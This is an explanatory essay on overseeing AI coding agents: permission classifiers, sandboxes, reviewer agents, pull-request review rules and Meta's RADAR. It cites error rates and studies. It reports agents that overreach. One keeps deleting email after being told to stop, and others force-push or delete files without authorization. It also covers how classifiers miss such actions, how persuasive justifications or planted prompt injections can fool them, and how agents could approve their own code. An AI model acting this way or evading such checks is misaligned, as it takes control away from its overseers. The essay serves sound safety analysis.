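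People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer them. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Reasons for intervening included a misunderstood task or wrong direction (65%) and a risky or destructive command (34%).

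Watching an agent work is useful for problems that develop gradually, such as the agent rewriting half the checkout page to fix a single comparison. The engineer can notice and stop this before she has lost much. Watching is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database, which may finish before she has read it. Yan cites a case in which an AI agent began deleting email from a safety researcher's real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to.

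Watching an agent also takes time. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and those who start several agents at once cannot watch them all.

None of these studies measured what share of dangerous actions people catch by watching, so the 9% interruption rate can't be used to tell whether watching is safer than answering prompts. People who give agents more freedom may not make up for it by being more careful elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that respondents who granted more autonomy tended to approve the remaining requests less carefully and did not report using more safeguards.

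Many of those respondents wanted the agent to stop only at certain points. They most often wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. An agent that asked only in such cases would interrupt far less often, but the agent or another system would have to recognize them.

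## Classifiers that decide which actions need a person

An agent that interrupts its user only for risky or unclear actions needs a way to recognize them. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as a research preview. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, auto mode is the default only in interactive sessions. Scripted runs, which have no user present, start in Manual mode and block any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

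### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code first applies the user's allow, deny and ask rules. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.

Much of the shipping fix would never reach the classifier. The agent can search for the comparison and change the line without review, and it can also run the tests if the engineer has saved a rule for "npm test". Pushing the branch to the shared codebase goes to the classifier, which normally allows it.

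Edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review and undo them later through version control. Files that hold the repository's own records or Claude Code's settings are an exception. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every command beginning with "python", because they would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier.

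The classifier works from written rules about what to block. By default, it blocks actions such as production releases and force-pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared branch. Some rules protect other human checks by stopping the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, or from approving its own. Users can override most rules, but only by naming the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, whereas "force-push this branch" does. A few rules are absolute, including the one against sending private data outside the company. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

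The classifier decides in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, block or allow, and its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage receives the same input but reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
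|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40. It also overturns some correct blocks, so the miss rate rises. It cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed, because it reviews only flagged actions.

### How certain the 17% is

The 52 overreaching actions came from real sessions at Anthropic in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range:

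(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 percentage points, or roughly 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is much more certain because it is based on 10,000 actions. The same formula gives it a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. The company also used this set to tune the first stage, which could make the results better than they would be on new cases.

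Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, including the model it runs on. In the later study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects. Neither figure replaces the 17%, because an overeager attempt to help is harder to judge than an obviously destructive command.

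In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but each change made the classifier worse overall.

The number of refusals is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms occur independently.

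### Hiding the agent's justifications

Before the classifier reviews an action, Claude Code removes the agent's tool output and all the agent's explanations, including the descriptions attached to its commands. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups.

Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could get a bad action approved. An agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, or that the branch was certainly its own. Worse, the tool output could contain instructions that an attacker planted in a web page to take over the agent (a prompt injection). A separate program scans that output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks suspicious.

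Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs on its set of overreaching actions. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool output. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. When the classifier received only the actions, without the user's messages, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

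Anthropic gives no figures for these variants. It also seems to have added the messages and the tool output together, so the test does not show how much damage the justifications alone did. The result is still a reason to doubt that more explanation always helps a reviewer, though the reviewer here was a model.

Hiding tool output from the classifier can remove information it needs to judge an action. Suppose the agent cancels "job abc123" on a shared computer, and the user never mentioned that job. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because hiding the output protects against planted instructions. In one case, Claude Code now supplies the missing information. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result.

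### When the decision returns to a person

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and continues working. In March, Anthropic described this as an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can see a list of refused actions and let the agent retry one.

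If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. In scripted runs, where there is nobody to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at the limit, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger these limits. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms. In practice they probably cluster, because a classifier that doesn't recognize a company's servers will block the same harmless upload each time. The limits are useful against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. They don't help with misses, because an action the classifier wrongly allows doesn't count toward either limit.

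Users who want to decide on certain actions themselves, such as every push, can write an ask rule, and auto mode will still prompt them. They can also tell the agent "don't push" in conversation, and the classifier will enforce it. But Claude Code can lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems.

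A few deletions skip the classifier and go straight to a person. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder, for example, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command, so an unattended session can continue without silence being treated as consent.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

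The comparison was not randomized. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people using it had presumably chosen it, and their skills, projects or habits may have differed from those of people who kept manual approval. For example, someone might keep manual approval because they work on a fragile production system, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would have no advantage. Auto mode sessions could plausibly be flagged more often, because a session might be flagged for a dangerous attempt that the classifier blocked. If the flagging rates were similar,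 the result would be good evidence that auto mode sessions had less serious harm, but not that auto mode was the cause.

### Sandboxes and Codex

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. If the shipping fix runs in a sandbox without network access, its test script can't change the production database, even if the command looks harmless and nobody reads it. But the limits apply regardless of intent, so an agent can still ruin files inside the project and can't make a legitimate download.

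Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on a user's own computer it is typically limited to the current project. It asks for permission when it needs more access. As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed the user as the default reviewer of these requests, so users had to turn on Auto-review, the automatic alternative, themselves.

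When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz and her co-authors at OpenAI illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

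Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% might be false alarms or dangerous requests that users had approved without reading. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, so it missed about 10%. This rate isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Auto-review's cases were synthetic and the two companies used different sets.

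OpenAI made a different choice about justifications. Its reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool output but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer can also look up information without changing anything. After three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the current turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

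Claude Code has a sandbox too, but as of May 2026 users had to turn it on, and it covered only shell commands and the programs they start. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless the user had changed that setting. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Trębacz and colleagues report that when sandboxes block too much, frustrated users switch to full access, where nothing enforces any limits.

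Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, compared the two products directly by running 72 scenarios with planted instructions 10 times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the checkers. Without any checker, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol without a checker, and Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

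### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

The same 128 tasks help explain why checkers do so badly on ambiguous requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave them to three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. During these runs, the three checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that the key didn't permit.

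Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the checkers had no way of knowing it. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
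| Misses, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False alarms, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False alarms, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent overreached only 24 times, and Codex's 84 times. The verdicts also varied between runs, with Claude Code's checker missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs.

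A stronger checker model did not solve the problem. With one, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Some of Codex's remaining misses come from a difference in policy. OpenAI says its reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. Yang and colleagues counted any action beyond the stated limits as a miss, however small the harm. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

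The study also measured how hiding tool output affects checkers. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner is listed in earlier tool output. In a common test setup with nine models, checkers that knew the limits but had no tool output missed 60% of the cancellations that broke them, compared with 4% when they had the output. When the request didn't state the limits, tool output did not reduce misses overall. The researchers did not plant malicious text in what the checkers read, so they measured the drawback of Anthropic's choice to hide tool output but not the protection it provides.

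Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an action beyond the limits. But the researchers had taken those sentences from the answer key. Real users would first have to foresee that the agent might, for example, delete a colleague's files, and by then they would have avoided most of the problem.

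The user could often supply the missing information if the agent asked, "Only your files, or everyone's?" Many respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey wanted this kind of check-in, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, but they did not measure how often an agent would have to interrupt the user.

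## Human review of pull requests written by agents

After the agent fixes the shipping rule, it opens a pull request, and someone has to decide whether the change belongs in the product. On a project without merge rules, anyone with write access can merge it without reading it. GitHub and similar platforms let a team block the merge until someone approves it, and the settings determine who can approve.

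### Settings that make an approval binding

On GitHub, a team first protects a branch, usually the one it releases from. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, it can then require a minimum number of approvals from people with write access. It can also name code owners for parts of the codebase and require an owner's approval for changes to those files. If the payments team owns the checkout code, an engineer from another team can't approve a shipping fix in that code alone.

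Agents often push more commits after a reviewer has approved their code, for example to fix a failed test. GitHub has an optional setting that cancels an approval when a new commit changes the diff. Without it, according to OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, buggy code can reach the main branch unreviewed, or an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge. A less strict option keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than whoever pushed last to approve the latest version. By default, administrators can bypass these rules.

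Anthropic warns in its guidance for engineering teams that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so a pull request can meet the requirement without a person approving it. Anthropic recommends giving every file a code owner, making sure the owners are people, and keeping their credentials away from agents, because an agent that can log in as a code owner could approve a change in that person's name.

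This loophole is older than coding agents. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop automated workflows from approving pull requests, because a developer could use one to get her own change merged without a second person's approval. GitHub initially allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for software supply chains, is stricter. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to the final version of a change. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Organizations may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, if no single person can influence its identity or its code. A coding agent might formally meet that condition even though any engineer can influence what it writes with a prompt.

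### GitHub's rules for its own agent

Separation of duties means that one person makes a change and a different person approves it. Agents blur this separation. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but if the agent is the author, the engineer who requested the change could approve it as if she were an independent reviewer.

GitHub closes this gap for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when someone asks the agent for a change, that person's approval does not count toward the required number of approvals, so someone else has to approve it too. The agent cannot approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own as ready for review.

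The rule against counting the requester's approval has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. GitHub's documentation describes the rule only for Copilot, so a team whose agent opens pull requests from another bot account should check whether the requester's approval counts.

A second Copilot product, which reviews code, only comments by default. Since September 2026, administrators can let its approvals count, for the whole repository or for certain file paths, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A new commit cancels its approval, as it would a person's. The announcement makes no exception for changes that Copilot's own agent wrote, so if a repository requires one approval and has this setting on, those changes may no longer need a second person's approval. Requiring approval from a human code owner would restore that check.

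A person also has to click a button before GitHub's automatic workflows, which often include the tests, run on the agent's code. Those workflows may have access to passwords and tokens. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can turn this step off to get test results sooner.

With the strictest settings, a team knows that a particular person approved a particular version. It does not know whether she read it.

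### What reviewers say they need

Developers say they hold agents to a higher standard. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they need more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one, while 27.6% said they need about the same and 11.3% said less. The survey asked each person the same questions about both kinds:

| | Human-written | AI-written |
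|---|---|---|
| **Main reason to consider a change verified** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| **Usual response to remaining doubt** | | |
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| **Common reason to stop reviewing** | | |
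| Unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents use tests more for AI-written code but are less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient. When the logic is not trivial, 65.0% run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one. Their caution makes sense if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that misread the shipping rule might test orders of $40 and $60, and both tests would pass.

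Unclear ownership means the reviewer doesn't know who can answer for the change. The share of respondents who wanted a named maintenance owner was about the same for both kinds of pull request (12.6% for AI-written, 13.8% for human-written). But 33.9% wanted the submitter of an AI-written change to state that they could explain and maintain it, about twice the share for human-written changes. A similar share, 35.6%, wanted a summary of which parts were generated and which a person had edited. The most common request was a clear statement of the change's intent and constraints.

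Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, such as business rules that weren't in the agent's input. For example, a rule might specify whether the $50 threshold applies before or after a discount.

These answers describe what respondents believe they do, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have steered them, including one about what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve. Respondents reported using about as many ways of checking non-trivial logic in AI-written code as in human-written code (an average of 2.9 compared with 3.0), so their higher standard for AI-written code seems to consist of different checks and a greater readiness to block pull requests.

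### How often a person reviews the change

Public records suggest that many agent-written pull requests never face this standard. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and only AI reviewers for another 22.7%. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

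It would be easy to blame these low numbers on agents, but the type of project seems to matter more. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of all pull requests of each kind:

| | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
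| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

A person took part in about 30% of each kind of pull request. Subtracting the compared projects from the total shows that a person took part in only about 10% of agent-written pull requests in the remaining projects. Those projects may do less review overall, whether a person or an agent writes the code.

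But human comments on agent-written pull requests were more often instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check (25.9%, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones). Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code closely, but the comment is not evidence of that. The other comments are not all evidence of close reading either, because the researchers counted a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review.

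The true amount of review could be higher or lower than these figures. Someone may read a change and merge it without leaving a trace, which Duma and colleagues count as no review. The person who took part may also be the one who asked the agent for the change, so the 30% is not a rate of independent review. The study doesn't report merged pull requests separately, which matters because an unreviewed change does no harm unless it is merged.

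When people review AI-written code, they seem to spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. That fits the survey, although worse code would also need more rounds. Reviewers could well be stricter with the agent-written changes they examine, even if most such changes get no human comment.

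### Whether reviewers get used to agents

Reviewers can also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

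The trend is clearer when each person's reviews are divided into tenths. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. The main alternative is that the agents improved, in which case it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more and comment less. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025 and the study had no measure of code quality. They offer several pieces of evidence for habituation, but most fit both explanations.

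In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written ones rose. Reviewers had therefore probably not become more lenient in general. But the rates would have changed in much the same way if the agents had improved and the human authors had not.

The drop in comments is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reasons for trusting agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. I find this unconvincing, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and they can reasonably check a reliable author less. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, as expected if people comment mainly when they want something changed.

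Another problem with the approval rate is that it counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of her three reviews is an approval, so the rate is 33%. If the agent's next pull request is better and needs only one comment before she approves it, the rate is 50%, although she approved one pull request each time. Better first drafts would therefore raise the approval rate even if reviewers were just as strict as before.

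The best evidence for habituation is a statistical model that predicted each person's approvals from the date and the number of reviews they had already done. The number of past reviews was the better predictor, whereas the date should matter most if better agents were the cause. However, the date and the review count increase together for every reviewer, and half of the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews, so the effect of one could easily be mistaken for the effect of the other. The study doesn't report a cleaner test, which would compare people who started reviewing agents in January with people who started in June. Better code should make the June newcomers more approving from their first review, whereas habituation should not.

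The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time is probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

Habituation is plausible, especially since Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. The researchers could measure that decline because they knew which commands were dangerous. Yu and colleagues' data can't be used to tell whether reviewers caught a smaller share of bad pull requests over time, because nobody knows which pull requests were bad.

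### What happened to the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study, looked for signs of fading attention in the wording of 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. It scored the comments on four measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often the comment named specific code, and whether it asked a question or proposed a change. None of these measures declined as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

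Reviewers were therefore writing fewer comments, but the comments were no vaguer. This counts against the idea that they had started writing empty remarks out of habit. It doesn't rule out habituation, since a reviewer who skips a file leaves no comment to measure.

The follow-up did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. It used a language model to place each comment in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, then measured the distance between the average positions of each person's early and late comments. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when each person's comments were shuffled at random. But people work on different features in different months, and comments written in the same week often concern the same code, so some of this difference would appear even if their reviewing habits had stayed the same.

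A company could not use the wording of comments as an early warning, because changes in approval tended to come before changes in how often comments named specific code, with little sign of the reverse. A program that used the language model's output to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), barely better than the 0.71 for labeling every comment "late".

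### Splitting a large change

A team can also make each review easier by having agents put unrelated changes in separate pull requests. Suppose the agent fixes the shipping rule and reorganizes the checkout code in the same pull request. The one line that affects what customers pay is then hard to spot among hundreds that shouldn't change how the code behaves. With two pull requests, a reviewer can check the fix against the shop's terms and check separately that the reorganization doesn't change behavior. She can also reject or revert one without losing the other.

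di Biase and colleagues tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019). Their 28 participants, a mix of professional developers and graduate students, reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-like game. The changes gave one enemy new behavior and moved a shared method to a different part of the code, and the researchers had planted three faults in them. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. Participants had first added features to the game themselves, so they knew the code, and they worked without a time limit.

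Reviewers of the split version reported fewer false alarms. The paper does not claim that they found more of the planted faults. Each group had 14 people looking for three faults, which gave only 42 chances to find one, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more. The result supports splitting as a way to reduce false alarms but leaves open whether it helps reviewers find more faults.

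Both groups also read the same code in total, so the experiment tested whether separating unrelated changes helps, not whether people review less code more carefully. The paper cites other research that found reviewers perform significantly better on small changes. Agents often produce far more than 100 lines, so the benefit could be larger for their code, but the experiment did not test this.

The time it takes to split a pull request is less of an obstacle when an agent does the work. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. It also suggests asking for a smaller one when the agent gives no plan, because a reviewer can otherwise spend several rounds on a large change that the agent never gets right.

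Splitting changes also creates more approvals. A team that divides each of 20 daily changes into three has 60 pull requests to approve. With that many, most of them small and harmless, reviewers might start approving by reflex. It makes sense to separate changes with different purposes or risks, but not to cut one coherent change into pieces just to make each diff short. A reviewer who sees only one piece may miss a fault in how the pieces work together.

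### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many agent-written pull requests. They also suggest flagging for a second look anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate changes alongside later defects. They did not test any of these proposals in their original study or their follow-up, and neither did Duma and colleagues or Rahman and colleagues in their studies.

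Rotation would help most where a few people do most of the reviewing. In a team where everyone already reviews agents' work, it would reassign changes without reducing how many each person reviews. A reviewer from outside the area is also less likely to know the project's unwritten rules, and survey respondents already consider following those rules a weak point of AI-written code. Code-owner rules further limit rotation because only an owner's approval satisfies them.

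Whether a long run of approvals is suspicious depends on how often the reviewer should approve. At the 36.8% approval rate in Yu and colleagues' data, ten reviews in a row would all be approvals about once in 20,000 times, if reviews were independent. But if an agent's work is good enough that a careful reviewer approves 95% of it, she has a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row. An audit should therefore have a second person re-review some of the approved changes, instead of treating the run as a sign of carelessness. Any faults the first reviewer missed would also give the team some evidence of how often its reviews miss faults.

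## Sorting changes by risk to decide who reviews them

A team can also let some changes merge without a human reviewer, if it can tell in advance which ones are unlikely to do harm. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe, makes this decision for up to 25,000 diffs a day.

### Two diffs enter RADAR

Suppose the online shop used RADAR and received two diffs. In one, the maintenance agent RACER deletes an unused function for an old holiday discount. The other is the free-shipping fix, which an agent wrote but an engineer submits under her own name.

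RADAR starts by sorting diffs into human-authored and automated ones. The shipping fix would probably count as human-authored, because Adams and colleagues say diffs in that group may contain AI-written code. Among the automated sources, a program that makes the same fully specified edit everywhere needs approval only once, and its diffs then skip individual review. RADAR checks each diff from a language model because the model's edits can vary.

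RACER works from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one type of task, and the next check is whether the runbook is eligible. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of diffs. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents, and excludes any with words such as "test" in their names so that the agent can't change test infrastructure without human oversight. Suppose the shop's dead-code runbook meets all these conditions.

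The shipping fix is eligible only if the engineer has a suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation. An intern would also need at least 60 days at the company. Suppose the engineer qualifies too.

Fixed rules then exclude some code regardless of its risk. RADAR does not handle open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, or anything that requires additional reviews. For diffs written by people, it also checks the CI results and looks for forbidden phrases and protected files. The shop could protect its whole checkout this way, which would send the shipping fix straight to a colleague, but suppose it has not.

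### What the risk score means

Both diffs now need a low enough risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm in production. Meta's model mainly predicts production incidents. RADAR uses the score's percentile rank among other diffs. At a threshold of P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify, while P20 admits the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half. P50 does not mean a 50% chance of an incident.

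By default, human-authored diffs must meet P5 and most AI-written ones P20, while runbooks with a strong safety record get P50. Organizations at Meta can set their own thresholds. One has effectively turned the score off for automated diffs and relies on the language-model review that follows.

Adams and colleagues give an example of the model's accuracy, in which it flags the riskiest 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 100,000 diffs would cause an incident:

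| | Would cause an incident | Would not | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (10,000) | 60 | 9,940 | 0.60% |
| **Not flagged** (90,000) | 40 | 89,960 | 0.04% |

A team that reviewed only the flagged diffs would read a tenth of the total and see 60% of the dangerous ones. But 99.4% of the diffs it read would be harmless, and 40 dangerous diffs would go unreviewed. RADAR therefore uses stricter thresholds and combines the score with other checks.

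Suppose the deletion scores at the 30th percentile for risk. It would fail at P20, but its runbook has a strong record, so the threshold is P50 and it passes. The shipping fix changes only one line, but that line is in the checkout, so the threshold is P5. The fix scores at the 12th percentile, so it fails and goes to a human reviewer, even though the model gave it a lower risk score than the deletion.

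A model trained on incidents may also underestimate the risk of changes like the shipping fix. If a mistake in that line charged a few customers for delivery, the shop might correct it without recording an incident.

### The language-model review and landing

The deletion then goes to a language model that reads the code. The model checks for listed signs of safety, such as removing dead code, changing only formatting or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes or major restructuring. It approves a diff automatically only if every change fits a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. It can also approve changes that simpler checks might flag as risky, such as a large but trivial cleanup.

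The deletion passes. If the shipping fix had scored below the 5th percentile, the model would have read it too, but would probably still have sent it to a colleague, because a change to what customers pay fits none of the safe categories.

RADAR also runs final checks with fixed rules, which Adams and colleagues do not describe in detail. The deletion then lands automatically after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

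When a human-authored diff passes, its author can ship it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

### Why safer diffs do not prove better review

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. The revert rate for RADAR-reviewed diffs was one third of the rate for other diffs, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was also 35% lower for RADAR-reviewed diffs. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a diff to closing it. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long.

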